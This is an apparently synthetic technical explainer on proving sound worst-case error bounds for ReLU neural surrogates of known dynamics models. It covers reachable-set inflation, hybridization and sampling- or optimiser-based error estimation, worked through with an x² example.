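# Sound error bounds for neural surrogates of a known dynamics model

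## Surrogates, reference models and worst-case error

A dynamics model takes the current state of a system and any inputs acting on it, and returns the next state or the rate at which the state is changing. Engineers write these models as equations or simulation programs, and use them to plan control actions and to check that a design avoids dangerous states. Some models are slow to run and others are hard to analyse, so engineers often replace them with neural networks trained to imitate them, called surrogates.

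Training always leaves some error. But the engineers still have the original rule, so they can compare it with the network over a whole region of states and look for an error bound, a number that the difference between them never exceeds. A proven bound turns the network's predictions into guaranteed statements about the original rule, though not about the physical system that the rule describes.

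### Why replace a model that one already has

Surrogates are usually built for speed. In *Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization*, Beja-Battais, Dupré and colleagues (2026) plan the operation of a pressurized water reactor that must follow changing demand on the electricity grid. A plan consists of 144 control-rod speeds, one for every ten minutes of the coming day, and testing it requires running an in-house solver for the reactor equations. They simulated 10,000 days with the solver and trained a small transformer network on most of them. The network runs 100 to 500 times faster than the solver.

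Even so, they use it only to find a good starting plan, and then optimise again on the full solver, because they have no guarantee of the network's accuracy. They also work out what a guarantee would imply. Suppose that the network's trajectory stays within M of the solver's for every plan, and that a plan's cost changes by at most K for each unit of change in the trajectory. (K is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes.) Then the plan with the lowest cost on the network has a cost on the solver at most 2KM higher than that of the solver's best plan. The result takes M as given, and a proven error bound is one way to supply it.

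Replacing a routine with a faster network does not always speed up the whole computation. In *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, Thümmler and Kuroda (2026) replaced one routine in a simulation of a collapsing star with a network that was 5.8 times faster per call, but the whole simulation ran at about the same speed. The routine took only 16.9% of the running time on the processor that determines the simulation's overall speed, so even a replacement that took no time would have made the simulation only about 1.2 times faster.

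Neural surrogates also help optimisers by supplying derivatives, the slopes of the objective with respect to each input, which many simulators do not supply. A network computes them by automatic differentiation, the technique also used to train it. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs* (2026) uses these derivatives to plan how to operate wells in an underground reservoir.

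Verification can be a reason to use a surrogate even when the original model is easy to run. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) replaces nonlinear equations, some of them only a line or two long. These are easy to evaluate, but proving something about all of their solutions is hard. Many tools also require a finite Lipschitz constant, which rules out even a square root near zero. Efficient tools do exist for systems, such as those defined by ReLU networks, that follow one linear law (plus a constant) in each of finitely many regions and switch laws at the boundaries.

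A rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(z, 0). Each layer of units feeds the next, and the network's output is a final weighted sum. As long as the same units stay on and the rest stay at zero, the network is a linear function plus a constant. Its slope changes only where a unit switches on or off, so the network divides its input space into finitely many flat-sided regions with one linear formula in each.

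### Plant, reference model and surrogate

The plant, the reference model and the surrogate are easy to confuse. The plant is the physical system, such as the reactor core with its actual fuel and temperatures. The reference model, written f, is the known equation, simulator or program that engineers use to describe the plant. For the reactor, it is a one-dimensional model that divides the core into six slices along its height. The surrogate, written N, is the neural network that approximates the reference model.

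An error bound compares the surrogate N with the reference model f, not with the plant. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a surrogate has the limitations of its simulator as well as its own approximation error.

Engineers often conflate a plant with its model. Lee (2015), in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the example of an electrical engineer who calls a differential equation "the system" and then declares the system stable, when stability is a property of the equation. Lee also points out that a software simulation of the equation is a different model, because it rounds numbers and integrates approximately. So "the known model" is ambiguous unless we specify whether f is the equation or the program that integrates it.

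The reference model f doesn't have to be an equation either. For one experiment in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) trained a network with about 4.2 million parameters on trajectories of the Lorenz equations, a standard chaotic system, and then trained a network with 66,947 parameters to imitate the large one. The large network is the reference model in that comparison, even if it matches the Lorenz equations poorly.

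### The worst-case error

Comparing a surrogate with its reference model requires a domain, which is a bounded set X of states plus ranges for any inputs and parameters. In one test case, Mathiesen and colleagues use a water tank whose level x obeys dx/dt = 1.5 − √x, with a domain from 0.1 to 10. An error bound over that domain does not apply to levels outside it, such as 11.

States usually have several components, so f(x) − N(x) is a list of numbers. The largest-component norm, written ‖·‖, is the largest absolute value in the list, so the difference (0.02, −0.05) has norm 0.05. A limit on this norm limits every component separately, which lets a verifier treat the outputs one at a time. The drawback is that the same limit applies to quantities in different units, such as a distance and an angle. In such cases, a separate limit can be set for each output.

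The worst-case error of the surrogate is

E = sup ‖f(x) − N(x)‖, over all x in X.

The supremum (sup) is the smallest number that no difference exceeds. If f and N are continuous and X is closed and bounded, the supremum is the maximum difference. An error bound is any number ε ≥ E, so ‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in X.

ε is a distance between states if f returns the next state, and a difference between rates if f returns a rate of change, as it does for the tank. For the tank, bounding how far apart the levels can drift requires a further argument.

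### A worked example

Take f(x) = x² on the domain [0, 1], read as a one-step map: each step squares the state, so 0.5 goes to 0.25 and then to 0.0625. For the surrogate take

N(x) = 0.5x + max(x − 0.5, 0).

On this domain x equals max(x, 0), so N is a ReLU network with two hidden units. Below 0.5 the unit max(x − 0.5, 0) is zero and N has slope 0.5. Above 0.5 the unit is positive, so N has slope 1.5 and N(x) = 1.5x − 0.5.

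| x | f(x) | N(x) | f(x) − N(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | −0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.625 | −0.0625 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two functions agree at 0, 0.5 and 1. A table of five points cannot show what happens between them, but completing the square does:

- for x from 0 to 0.5, f(x) − N(x) = x² − 0.5x = (x − 0.25)² − 1/16;
- for x from 0.5 to 1, f(x) − N(x) = x² − 1.5x + 0.5 = (x − 0.75)² − 1/16.

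A square is never negative, so the difference is at least −1/16, and it reaches that value at 0.25 and 0.75. On each half of the domain the square is at most 1/16, so the difference is at most zero. The worst-case error E is therefore exactly 1/16, or 0.0625.

The construction comes from Yarotsky's *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016), which joins 2^m + 1 evenly spaced points on the parabola with straight lines. The worst-case error is 2^(−2m−2), so doubling the number of pieces cuts the error to a quarter. The network N is the case m = 1, where the error is 1/16. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) gets the same value from the standard formula for straight-line interpolation, which multiplies the square of the spacing by the second derivative and divides by eight: (1/2)² × 2/8 = 1/16.

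A claim is sound if it does not overstate the truth, so an error bound ε is sound if ε ≥ E. In the example, 1/16 is sound, and so is 0.1, though it is looser than necessary. The value 0.06 is not sound. It is only 0.0025 too small, but the difference exceeds it for every x between 0.2 and 0.3 and between 0.7 and 0.8, which is a fifth of the domain.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Training normally minimises an average error over sampled inputs, and modellers usually report an average error too. In the x² example, the mean absolute error is 1/24, about 0.042, which is two-thirds of the maximum error of 0.0625. A trained network's maximum error can be many times its mean. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) fitted a network to a wavy function of one variable from 1,000 samples. Its mean absolute error was 0.0028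 and its maximum error was 0.19, nearly seventy times as large.

Mathiesen and colleagues found the same problem in a network that predicts the next fifty states of a simple two-dimensional system. The mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, yet their verifier found starting states from which the prediction was off by more than 0.1. Some of that contrast comes from the squaring, since the typical error is about 0.045 (the x² surrogate's mean squared error is almost the same, at 1/480). The location of the failures is more informative, because they lay near a corner of the domain, where training samples are often sparse. In physical simulations, large errors can also occur where the physics changes abruptly. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) describes surrogates that fail silently at shocks, fronts and contact, returning plausible answers.

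Errors in the corners of the domain and at contacts matter for a safety argument because a controlled system may spend a long time in a corner or pass through a contact on every cycle. Unlike the average error, the worst-case error does not depend on how often each state appears in the sample.

### Reachable sets

Safety questions usually concern many starting states at once. For a map x(k+1) = f(x(k)) and a set of starting states, the reachable set at step k is the set of all states the model can be in after k steps. Computing it exactly by simulation would take infinitely many runs, according to *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming* (2025), so verifiers enclose it in a larger set of a convenient shape, such as a box. The excess can build up from step to step, which *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) calls the wrapping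 effect.

A computed set is sound if it contains every state the model can reach. If a sound set contains no dangerous states, the model cannot reach one. But the set may also contain states the model cannot reach, so the model may be safe even if the set includes a dangerous state. Abate and colleagues describe their own procedure as sound but not complete.

A surrogate without an error bound gives no such guarantee, as two steps of the x² example show. The initial set contains all states between 0.5 and 0.6. The reference model takes this set to [0.25, 0.36] and then to [0.0625, 0.1296], while the surrogate takes it to [0.25, 0.4] and then to [0.125, 0.2]. Someone relying on the surrogate would conclude that the state stays above 0.12, but the reference model reaches 0.0625. Inflation corrects this by enlarging the surrogate's set by ε at every step, and it needs its own proof. Abate and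 colleagues use the term "neural abstraction" for a surrogate with a proven ε, treated as a model with a disturbance of size at most ε.

Repeated steps can also take the state outside the domain X, where a bound over X is no longer useful. A surrogate that runs in a loop receives its own outputs as inputs, and small errors can carry the state into regions its training data didn't cover. This routinely happened in Thümmler and Kuroda's stellar simulation. Across fourteen networks, error on held-out data was almost no help in predicting how long a run would last, once they allowed for differences between network families.

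### What a known reference model makes possible

Completing the square worked because x² is a formula. The calculation is far harder for a reactor model, but the question is of the same kind. Since f and N are definite functions and E is a definite number, ε ≥ E is a mathematical claim that is either true or false. *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (Bemporad, 2026) assumes only that f can be evaluated at any chosen point of the domain, which is enough to search for the point of largest error. With a formula for f, a verifier can also establish properties of f between the evaluated points.

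Recorded data, such as a log of the water level in a real tank, contain finitely many noisy readings, and nobody can go back and take a reading at another state. As Berner and colleagues remark, an unknown function can take any values between the samples, so the data alone put no limit on the worst-case error. Extra assumptions help only if they are strong. Berner and colleagues prove that even if the unknown function is itself a ReLU network of known size, with 15 inputs, seven layers and bounded weights, any method would need more samples than there are atoms in the universe to approximate it everywhere to within 1/1024.

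When the dynamics model f is known, researchers support their error bounds with mathematical arguments, searches for large errors by sampling or optimising over the domain, and machine-checked proofs. The proofs use satisfiability solvers, interval and Taylor bounds on small regions, or mixed-integer optimisation. Researchers also test the resulting reachable sets in benchmark experiments and take measurements on physical systems to gather evidence about the plant itself.

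## The argument from an error bound to a sound reachable set

An error bound ε limits how far apart the reference model f and the surrogate N can be after one step from the same state. Reachability analysis covers many steps, and the two models are usually in different states after the first. Inflation handles this by treating the surrogate's error as an unknown disturbance of size at most ε at every step. It assigns no probabilities to the disturbance, so the enlarged set has to contain the result of every disturbance within the bound.

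### The proof for discrete steps

Take any sequence of states x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on that follows the reference model, so that x(k+1) = f(x(k)), and suppose that every state in it lies in the domain X. Define d(k) as the difference between the state that the reference model moves to and the state that the surrogate predicts from the same x(k):

d(k) = x(k+1) − N(x(k)) = f(x(k)) − N(x(k)).

Rearranging gives x(k+1) = N(x(k)) + d(k). Since x(k) is in X, the error bound gives ‖d(k)‖ ≤ ε. So the sequence is also a trajectory of the surrogate with a disturbance of size at most ε.

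The proof is short because it evaluates the surrogate at the reference model's state x(k), not at the state the surrogate would have reached by itself. Each step then involves only one new error, which the bound covers.

Let R(0) contain all the starting states, and let R(k+1) contain every state N(x) + d with x in R(k) and ‖d‖ ≤ ε. If x(k) is in R(k), then x(k+1) = N(x(k)) + d(k) is in R(k+1). Since x(0) is in R(0), it follows by induction that x(k) is in R(k) for every k. The argument still works if a verifier replaces R(k) with a set that contains it and has a simpler shape.

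When ‖·‖ is the largest-component norm, inflating a box means moving each side outwards by ε. A different norm needs a different inflation. The error (0.05, 0.05) has a largest component of 0.05 but a Euclidean length of about 0.071, so a disc of radius 0.05 does not contain it.

### The proof for differential equations

Abate and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for differential equations. They define a trajectory as a curve x(t) that stays in X over a time interval and obeys dx/dt = f(x) throughout. Given such a curve, let

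d(t) = dx/dt − N(x(t)) = f(x(t)) − N(x(t)).

The error bound again gives ‖d(t)‖ ≤ ε at every instant, and dx/dt = N(x) + d(t) by definition. The curve is therefore a trajectory of the surrogate with a disturbance of at most ε.

The proof doesn't solve either equation, and it doesn't need f to have a finite Lipschitz constant. The theorem therefore applies to equations such as dx/dt = √x, where one solution starting from x = 0 stays at zero forever and another follows x = t²/4. It holds for every trajectory, so it covers both.

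Some reference models include a disturbance, such as wind on an aircraft, so that dx/dt = f(x) + w(t) with ‖w(t)‖ ≤ δ. The difference between the true rate and the surrogate's rate is then f(x) − N(x) + w(t), and by the triangle inequality its norm is at most ε + δ. A network error of 0.05 and a wind disturbance of 0.02 therefore require an inflation of 0.07. Abate and colleagues use ε for this total instead, so their condition on the network is ‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε − δ. The bounds add in the same way for discrete steps.

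### Three steps of the x² example

For f(x) = x² and its two-piece surrogate on [0, 1], the worst-case error is 1/16, or 0.0625. Both functions increase over the domain, so following the endpoints of an interval is enough. Starting from [0.7, 0.8], the surrogate gives [0.55, 0.7], and inflation by 0.0625 on each side widens this to [0.4875, 0.7625]. The next step starts from the widened interval.

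| Step | Reference model | Surrogate alone | Surrogate with inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.7, 0.8] | [0.7, 0.8] | [0.7, 0.8] |
| 1 | [0.49, 0.64] | [0.55, 0.7] | [0.4875, 0.7625] |
| 2 | [0.2401, 0.4096] | [0.325, 0.55] | [0.18125, 0.70625] |
| 3 | [0.0576, 0.1678] | [0.1625, 0.325] | [0.028125, 0.621875] |

The inflated interval contains the reference model's interval at every step, while the surrogate's uninflated interval misses part of it from the first step on. After three steps, however, the inflated interval is more than five times as wide as the reference model's.

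Inflation also corrects the earlier example that started from [0.5, 0.6], where using the surrogate alone led to the false conclusion that the state stays above 0.12. With inflation, the second interval is [0.03125, 0.29375], which contains the reference model's interval of [0.0625, 0.1296].

### Why a safe verdict transfers and an unsafe one does not

Suppose a verifier shows that no trajectory of the disturbed surrogate leads from a starting state to a dangerous state. As long as the reference model stays in X, each of its trajectories is also a trajectory of the disturbed surrogate, so it cannot reach a dangerous state either.

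The same reasoning works for any property that every trajectory must have. Asarin, Dang and Girard (2007), in *Hybridization methods for the analysis of nonlinear systems*, prove a similar inclusion for an older kind of simplified model. They note that the inclusion preserves eventuality properties as well as safety, so if every trajectory of the simplified model eventually reaches a target, every trajectory of the original does too.

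An unsafe verdict doesn't transfer to the reference model because the disturbed surrogate can reach states that the reference model can't. In the x² example, suppose that the state must be below 0.6 after two steps. The inflated interval reaches 0.70625, so the verdict is unsafe. Reaching that value requires starting from 0.8 and adding a disturbance of 0.0625 at both steps. But x² is never above the surrogate on [0, 1], so the reference model never produces a positive disturbance, and its state is below 0.41 after two steps.

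A more precise description of the error can remove a false alarm like this. The difference x² − N(x) always lies between −0.0625 and 0. If the verifier allows only pushes in that range, the second interval is [0.18125, 0.55], which proves that the state is below 0.6. Asarin and colleagues' definition allows this because their error term can come from any set that contains the actual differences. If the system already has a disturbance, the verifier combines the disturbance set and the error set by taking their Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of one element from each. For example, a disturbance between −0.01 and 0.01 widens the range of pushes to [−0.0725, 0.01].

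Sometimes nobody knows whether an unsafe verdict is a false alarm. In *Algorithmic Analysis of Nonlinear Hybrid Systems*, Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi analysed a predator-prey model in which a controller releases k extra prey whenever the prey population falls to its lower limit. Their tool verified that the predator population stays between 100 and 350 for values of k up to 200. For larger k, they found trajectories with more than 350 predators in their simplified model, but noted that the original model might have none. The options are then to use a tighter approximation or to look for an unsafe trajectory of the reference model.

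### What the proof requires

The proof uses the error bound at particular states, and each use has to be legitimate. Several ordinary shortcuts break it.

One mistake is to inflate the set only after the last step. In the x² example, the surrogate alone gives [0.325, 0.55] after two steps, and widening that by 0.0625 gives [0.2625, 0.6125]. The reference model reaches 0.2401, which is outside that interval. The error in the first step changes where the second step starts, so the surrogate's second step has to start from the inflated set.

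The proof can also fail if the domain leaves out inputs or parameters. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, by Althoff, Frehse and Girard, defines reachability analysis as covering all initial states and all admissible inputs and parameters. If f depends on a parameter p as well as x, the proof evaluates the bound at the pair (x, p), so the bound must hold for every pair that can occur. Suppose the reference model is px², with p between 0.9 and 1.1, and the surrogate ignores p. The bound of 0.0625 holds for p = 1 but not for the whole range. At p = 0.9 and x = 5/6, the reference model gives 0.625 and the surrogate gives 0.75. This difference of 0.125 is the worst case, so the required inflation is twice as large.

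The bound must also apply to the quantity the verifier propagates, either the rate of change or the next state. For example, the water tank follows dx/dt = 1.5 − √x, and a surrogate might give a rate within 0.01 of the true one. Euler's method multiplies the surrogate's rate by a time step and adds the result to the current level. With a time step of 0.1, the surrogate's error contributes at most 0.001 per step. But Euler's method also treats the rate as constant during the step, which adds an error of about 0.00125 from a level of 1. Inflating the computed set by 0.001 per step would therefore be unsound. Inflating it by the full 0.01 would be enough here, but only because the time step is small. A verifier can instead enclose the solutions of dx/dt = N(x) + d over the whole time step, or bound the time-stepping error separately.

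A bound on the next state leaves a different gap. If f returns the state one second later, the inflated sets are guaranteed to contain the state only at whole seconds. Between those times, a vehicle could touch an obstacle and be clear of it by the next second.

Some surrogates predict many future states in one evaluation. The network of Mathiesen and colleagues, for example, predicts fifty. If a bound ε covers all fifty outputs, the verifier inflates each predicted state by ε once, and errors compound only if the last prediction becomes the starting state for another fifty. Mathiesen and colleagues certified a bound of 0.1 on 99.03% of their network's domain, so the inflation argument is valid only for starting states in that part of the domain.

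This argument assumes that ε is a valid error bound, which must be proved separately, and that the set computation does not lose reachable states through rounding.

### When the inflated set leaves the domain

The bound for the x² surrogate holds on [0, 1] and can fail outside that interval. At 1.2 the reference model gives 1.44 and the surrogate gives 1.3, a difference of 0.14, which is more than twice the bound. Once the inflated set extends beyond the domain, the next step of the proof has no error bound for the states outside it.

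This can happen even when the reference model stays well inside. Starting from [0, 0.1], the surrogate gives [0, 0.05], and inflation widens this to [−0.0625, 0.1125]. The negative part comes from the inflation, since a square can't be negative. The calculation in the table has the same problem at its fourth step, when the lower end falls to about −0.048.

Here the verifier can intersect the inflated set with the domain [0, 1] and continue. The square of a number between 0 and 1 is also between 0 and 1, so every state that the reference model can reach from the domain is in the domain. By the theorem, every such state is also in the inflated set, so it is in the intersection. The verifier therefore discards only states that the reference model cannot reach.

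Repeating this step gives a guarantee for all future time. The upper end moves from 0.1 to 0.1125, then to 0.11875, and approaches 0.125 from below, so a state that starts in [0, 0.1] never exceeds 0.125. The reference model's state shrinks towards zero, but the inflated set does not, because each step adds another 0.0625.

Intersecting with the domain is sound only because f keeps the state in the domain, a property of the reference model that must be proved separately. It would be unsound for f(x) = x + 0.3, which takes 0.9 to 1.2. Intersecting with [0, 1] would remove that state and all that follow from it, so the calculation would miss a dangerous region beyond 1.

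One way to prove that the state of a differential equation stays in the domain is to check the direction of motion at the boundary. The water tank's domain runs from 0.1 to 10. The level rises at about 1.18 at the lower end and falls at about 1.66 at the upper end, so it can't cross either one.

Abate and colleagues define trajectories and dangerous states to lie within the domain X, and they cut off each region of their simplified model at the edge of X. The theorem is correct under these definitions, but it covers a solution only until that solution first leaves X. A solution that leaves X and later enters a dangerous region does not count as a trajectory. Users who want a guarantee about every solution need to show that none leaves X, or choose a larger domain and prove a new bound over it.

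### How far apart two trajectories can drift

Instead of propagating sets, one can run the surrogate from a single starting state and ask how far its trajectory could be from the reference model's. Let x(t) follow the reference model and z(t) follow the surrogate without a disturbance, both from the same state. The difference between their rates of change is

f(x) − N(z) = [f(x) − N(x)] + [N(x) − N(z)].

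The first bracket has norm at most ε while x is in X. The second has norm at most L‖x − z‖, where L is a Lipschitz constant of N. If g is the gap ‖x − z‖, then g starts at zero and grows at a rate of at most ε + Lg. A gap that grew at exactly that rate would equal

(ε/L)(e^{Lt} − 1),

as one can check by differentiating: the derivative is εe^{Lt}, which is ε plus L times the formula. The actual gap can't be larger.

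For ε = 0.01 and L = 2, the limit at t = 1 is 0.005 × (e² − 1), or about 0.032. At t = 3 it is 0.005 × (e⁶ − 1), or about 2.0, which is 200 times ε and too large to be useful if the domain is only one or two units wide.

A ReLU network always has a finite Lipschitz constant, so this version applies even where f has none. Grouping the terms around f(x) − f(z) instead gives the same formula with a Lipschitz constant of f, if z also stays in X. Asarin and colleagues use that version to measure how loose their simplified model is. They compare the original with every disturbed trajectory, so the disturbance can add to the approximation error. If the disturbance can have size up to ε in any direction, the rates can differ by 2ε. In the example, the excess in the exact reachable set at t = 1 is then at most 0.064, rather than 0.032.

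The exponential formula often gives a very loose bound, because L limits how strongly the network can change a gap but doesn't distinguish stretching from shrinking. Suppose N(x) = −2x and ε = 0.01. The Lipschitz constant is 2, so the formula again allows a gap of 2.0 at t = 3. But this surrogate pulls trajectories together. A gap g shrinks at a rate of 2g while the error adds at most 0.01, so the gap never exceeds 0.005. A verifier that propagates sets through N accounts for this shrinking automatically.

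Set propagation also uses the slope in the region where the set lies. The x² surrogate has slopes of 0.5 and 1.5, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.5. This constant bounds the gap after two steps by 1.5 × 0.0625 + 0.0625, or 0.15625. Widening the surrogate's interval of [0.325, 0.55] by this amount at each end gives [0.16875, 0.70625]. Step-by-step inflation gave [0.18125, 0.70625]. The upper end is the same because it passes through the steeper piece in both steps. The lower end is tighter because the first inflation moves it below 0.5, where the slope is smaller.

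In higher dimensions, the wrapping effect can outweigh the improvement. Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and colleagues note in *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis* that no existing algorithm for nonlinear differential equations is free of this effect. They write that in many algorithms the tightness of the result depends mainly on the approximation error and the choice of shape.

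### Hybridization

Verification researchers replaced nonlinear equations with simpler ones plus an error term long before they used neural networks to do so. The technique is called hybridization because it produces a hybrid system, which follows one law of motion at a time and switches between laws. In *Linear phase-portrait approximations for nonlinear hybrid systems*, Henzinger and Wong-Toi (1996) used simplified systems of this kind that a program could analyse.

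Henzinger and colleagues illustrate the method with a thermostat in their longer account. The temperature x changes at a rate of 5 − x when the heater is on and −x when it is off. The heater switches off at 3 and on at 1, and the aim is to prove that the heater is on for less than half of the first 60 time units. Henzinger and colleagues split the temperature range at 2 and replaced the formula in each part with a range of constant rates. For example, when the heater is on and the temperature is between 1 and 2, the rate is between 3 and 4. This is equivalent to a constant rate of 3.5 with a disturbance of at most 0.5.

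The first attempt failed because the simplified model allowed the heater to run between 27.8% and 50.0% of the time, which did not exclude half. Henzinger and colleagues then split one of the regions again, at 1.5, and the range narrowed to between 30.7% and 48.1%, which proved the claim. The original equations can be solved exactly in this case, and over a full cycle the heater runs for about 39% of the time.

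They also proved that if a system would still be safe after all its conditions were relaxed slightly, then refinement will eventually produce a split fine enough to prove it safe. If a system is safe but has no such margin, there may be no split that proves it safe.

Asarin and colleagues use a better approximation on each piece. They divide the domain into a mesh of small cells and, in each cell, replace f with a linear function plus a constant, chosen so that the sum agrees with f at the cell's corners. They add an error term large enough to cover the difference. For a function with bounded second derivatives, they give a formula for this term, which in one dimension reduces to the straight-line interpolation formula that gave 1/16 for x². The x² surrogate is the approximation their construction gives with two cells.

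Their proof that the simplified system includes every original trajectory follows the same steps as the one for neural networks, with the error term defined as the difference between the two rates. It also assumes that a trajectory crosses between cells only finitely many times in a finite period. Abate and colleagues' theorem does not need this assumption because it treats the network as a single function over the whole domain.

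The drawback of a mesh is the number of cells. In Asarin and colleagues' construction, each cube of an n-dimensional grid splits into n! cells (5,040 in seven dimensions), and the number of cubes grows exponentially with n. Abate and colleagues note that tools for hybrid systems rarely handle models with more than about a hundred regions. Training a ReLU network sets the boundaries between its regions, so the network can use large regions where f is nearly straight and small ones where it curves. The networks in Abate and colleagues' main experiments had between 6 and 32 regions.

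The tradeoff is that a network doesn't have the convenient error formula, because its pieces need not agree with f at any particular points. Its ε has to come from a proof about the trained network. Mathiesen and colleagues point out that ε can differ between regions, so a verifier can inflate less where the network is more accurate.

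## Sampling the error: what tests and optimisers can establish

The simplest way to check a surrogate is to run it and the reference model at many states and record the largest difference. That number is a lower bound on the worst-case error E, because E is at least as large as the difference at any single state. An error bound has to be an upper bound, so tests can refute a proposed bound ε but can't prove that it holds.

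In the x² example, tests at 0, 0.5 and 1 find no error, although E is 0.0625. A test at 0.2 finds a difference of 0.06, which proves that 0.05 is not a sound bound but doesn't show whether 0.06 is one.

Random tests reliably find large errors only if those errors cover a reasonable share of the domain. The difference exceeds 0.06 on a fifth of the domain, so 20 random tests would all miss that region about 1% of the time. If an error occupied a millionth of the domain, 100,000 random tests would all miss it about 90% of the time.

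### From samples to a proof

A claim about untested states requires a limit on how fast the difference function f(x) − N(x) can change. Suppose it has a Lipschitz constant K, and every state in the domain is within a distance r of some tested state. For any state x, let s be the nearest tested state. Then

‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ‖f(s) − N(s)‖ + K‖x − s‖.

The first term on the right is at most the largest sampled error, and the second is at most K·r. This holds for every x, so

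E ≤ largest sampled error + K·r.

For the grid of 0, 0.5 and 1, no point is farther than 0.25 from a sample, so r = 0.25. The sampled errors are all zero, so the bound is 0.25K. On this domain the slope of x² is at most 2 and the slope of N is at most 1.5, so their sum, 3.5, is a valid K for the difference. The resulting bound of 0.875 is sound, but it is 14 times E.

Adding the two constants allows for one function rising steeply while the other falls, but a good surrogate rises and falls with the reference model. The slope of their difference is 2x − 0.5 on the lower half of the domain and 2x − 1.5 on the upper half, so it stays between −0.5 and 0.5. Using K = 0.5 gives a bound of 0.125.

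This is still twice E, because the formula lets the error grow at the maximum slope all the way to the midpoint between two samples. The actual slope falls to zero there. Knowing the second derivative, which is 2 on each half, removes the excess, since the interpolation formula then gives exactly 1/16. The same three tests therefore support very different bounds:

| Known property of f − N | Bound from the three tests |
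|---|---|
| None | No bound |
| Separate constants for f and N (2 and 1.5) | 0.875 |
| Constant for the difference (0.5) | 0.125 |
| Second derivative on each half (2) | 0.0625 |

More tests don't always improve the bound. Adding 0.25 and 0.75 to the grid halves r but raises the largest sampled error from zero to 0.0625, so the bound for K = 0.5 stays at 0.125. A verifier can get a tighter bound by combining neighbouring samples. Between 0 and 0.25, the error can grow at a rate of at most K from zero at one end and from 0.0625 at the other, so it can't exceed 0.09375, the value at which the two limits meet. By symmetry, the same limit applies to the other three intervals, so 0.09375 is a sound bound for the whole domain.

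### How many tests a grid needs

Suppose the term K·r must be at most 0.001. If each of n tests is at the midpoint of an interval of width 1/n, then r = 1/(2n). Meeting the limit takes 250 tests when K = 0.5 and 1,750 when K = 3.5.

In higher dimensions, the grid needs that many tests along every axis. With 250 per axis, the total is 62,500 in two dimensions, 15.6 million in three and about 6 × 10¹⁶ in seven. At a million evaluations per second, the seven-dimensional grid would take about 1,900 years. The effect of a loose constant also grows with dimension. Using 3.5 instead of 0.5 multiplies the number of tests by seven in one dimension and by more than 800,000 in seven.

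### Searching for the largest error

An optimiser can concentrate its tests where the error seems large. Bemporad (January 2026, revised April) uses such a search both to train the surrogate and to measure its worst-case error.

The training minimises an approximation to the largest error on the training samples. The exact maximum is awkward to minimise because it has kinks where one sample replaces another as the worst, and fast gradient-based methods work best on smooth functions. If the errors on n samples are a₁ to aₙ, the smooth version is

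(1/γ) log Σ [exp(γaₖ) + exp(−γaₖ)], summed over all n samples.

The exponentials make the largest error dominate the sum, and including both signs makes positive and negative errors count equally. The result exceeds the true maximum by at most log(2n)/γ. For errors of 1 and 2 and γ = 10, the value Bemporad normally uses, it gives 2.000005. For errors of 0.01 and 0.02 it gives about 0.14, so γ has to suit the scale of the errors. A poor choice can produce a worse network, but it doesn't affect whether a later bound on that network is valid.

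After training, a global optimiser searches the domain for the state with the largest difference between f and N. The method adds that state and its correct output to the training set, trains again and repeats the search. It stops when the largest error found is below a chosen threshold or when the computing budget runs out. Because the error can rise from one round to the next, the method keeps the best network from any round. Counterexample-guided training uses a similar loop with a solver instead of an optimiser.

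Bemporad tests the method on a pendulum with friction and a spring that stiffens as it bends. The reference model is a program that integrates the pendulum's equations over 0.1 seconds. The domain covers angles from −π to π, velocities from −5 to 5 rad/s and applied torques from −2 to 2 Nm. One network with ten ReLU units and an extra linear term predicts the next angle, and another predicts the next velocity. After 100 initial samples and 50 rounds of searching, the reported error bounds were 0.081 rad (about 4.6 degrees) for the angle and 2.64 rad/s for the velocity. Each network took at most about three minutes on a laptop.

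A velocity error of 2.64 rad/s is large for a domain that stops at 5 rad/s. Bemporad reports it as a relative error of 5.67%, which is low because the spring is stiff enough to accelerate the pendulum to more than 40 rad/s in a single step. Those velocities are far outside the domain, so the bound doesn't apply to the next step.

In another of Bemporad's examples, the network imitates a controller with four inputs. After training on 100,000 random samples, the largest error found was 0.399 with the usual squared-error loss and 0.398 with the smoothed maximum. Training on 1,000 initial samples and 1,000 chosen by the search reduced this to 0.065, but took 37 minutes instead of just over one. An error of 0.399 at one state shows that the worst-case error is at least that large, but 0.065 is only the largest error that the optimiser found in the better network, so its true worst-case error could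 be higher.

Bemporad also searches separately for the largest positive and negative differences. For the x² surrogate, exact searches would give the range from −0.0625 to 0 that removed a false alarm earlier. Another option is to train a second network to estimate the size of the error at each state, then search for the factor that scales this estimate up enough to cover every error. These refined bounds also depend on each search finding the true maximum.

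### Why the optimiser's result is not yet a sound bound

If the optimiser finds the exact maximum, its result equals E and is a sound bound. Otherwise, the result is below E, like that of any other test.

The optimiser in Bemporad's examples, DIRECT, divides the domain into boxes, evaluates the centre of each and keeps dividing the boxes that look most promising or are still large. On the x² example, it would start at 0.5, where the error is zero. Dividing the domain into thirds adds tests at 1/6 and 5/6, where the error is 0.0556. Dividing the two outer thirds again raises the largest error found to 0.0617. Further divisions bring it closer to the true maximum of 0.0625, but in exact arithmetic the reported value stays slightly too small however long the search runs, because repeated division into thirds never puts a centre at exactly 0.25 or 0.75.

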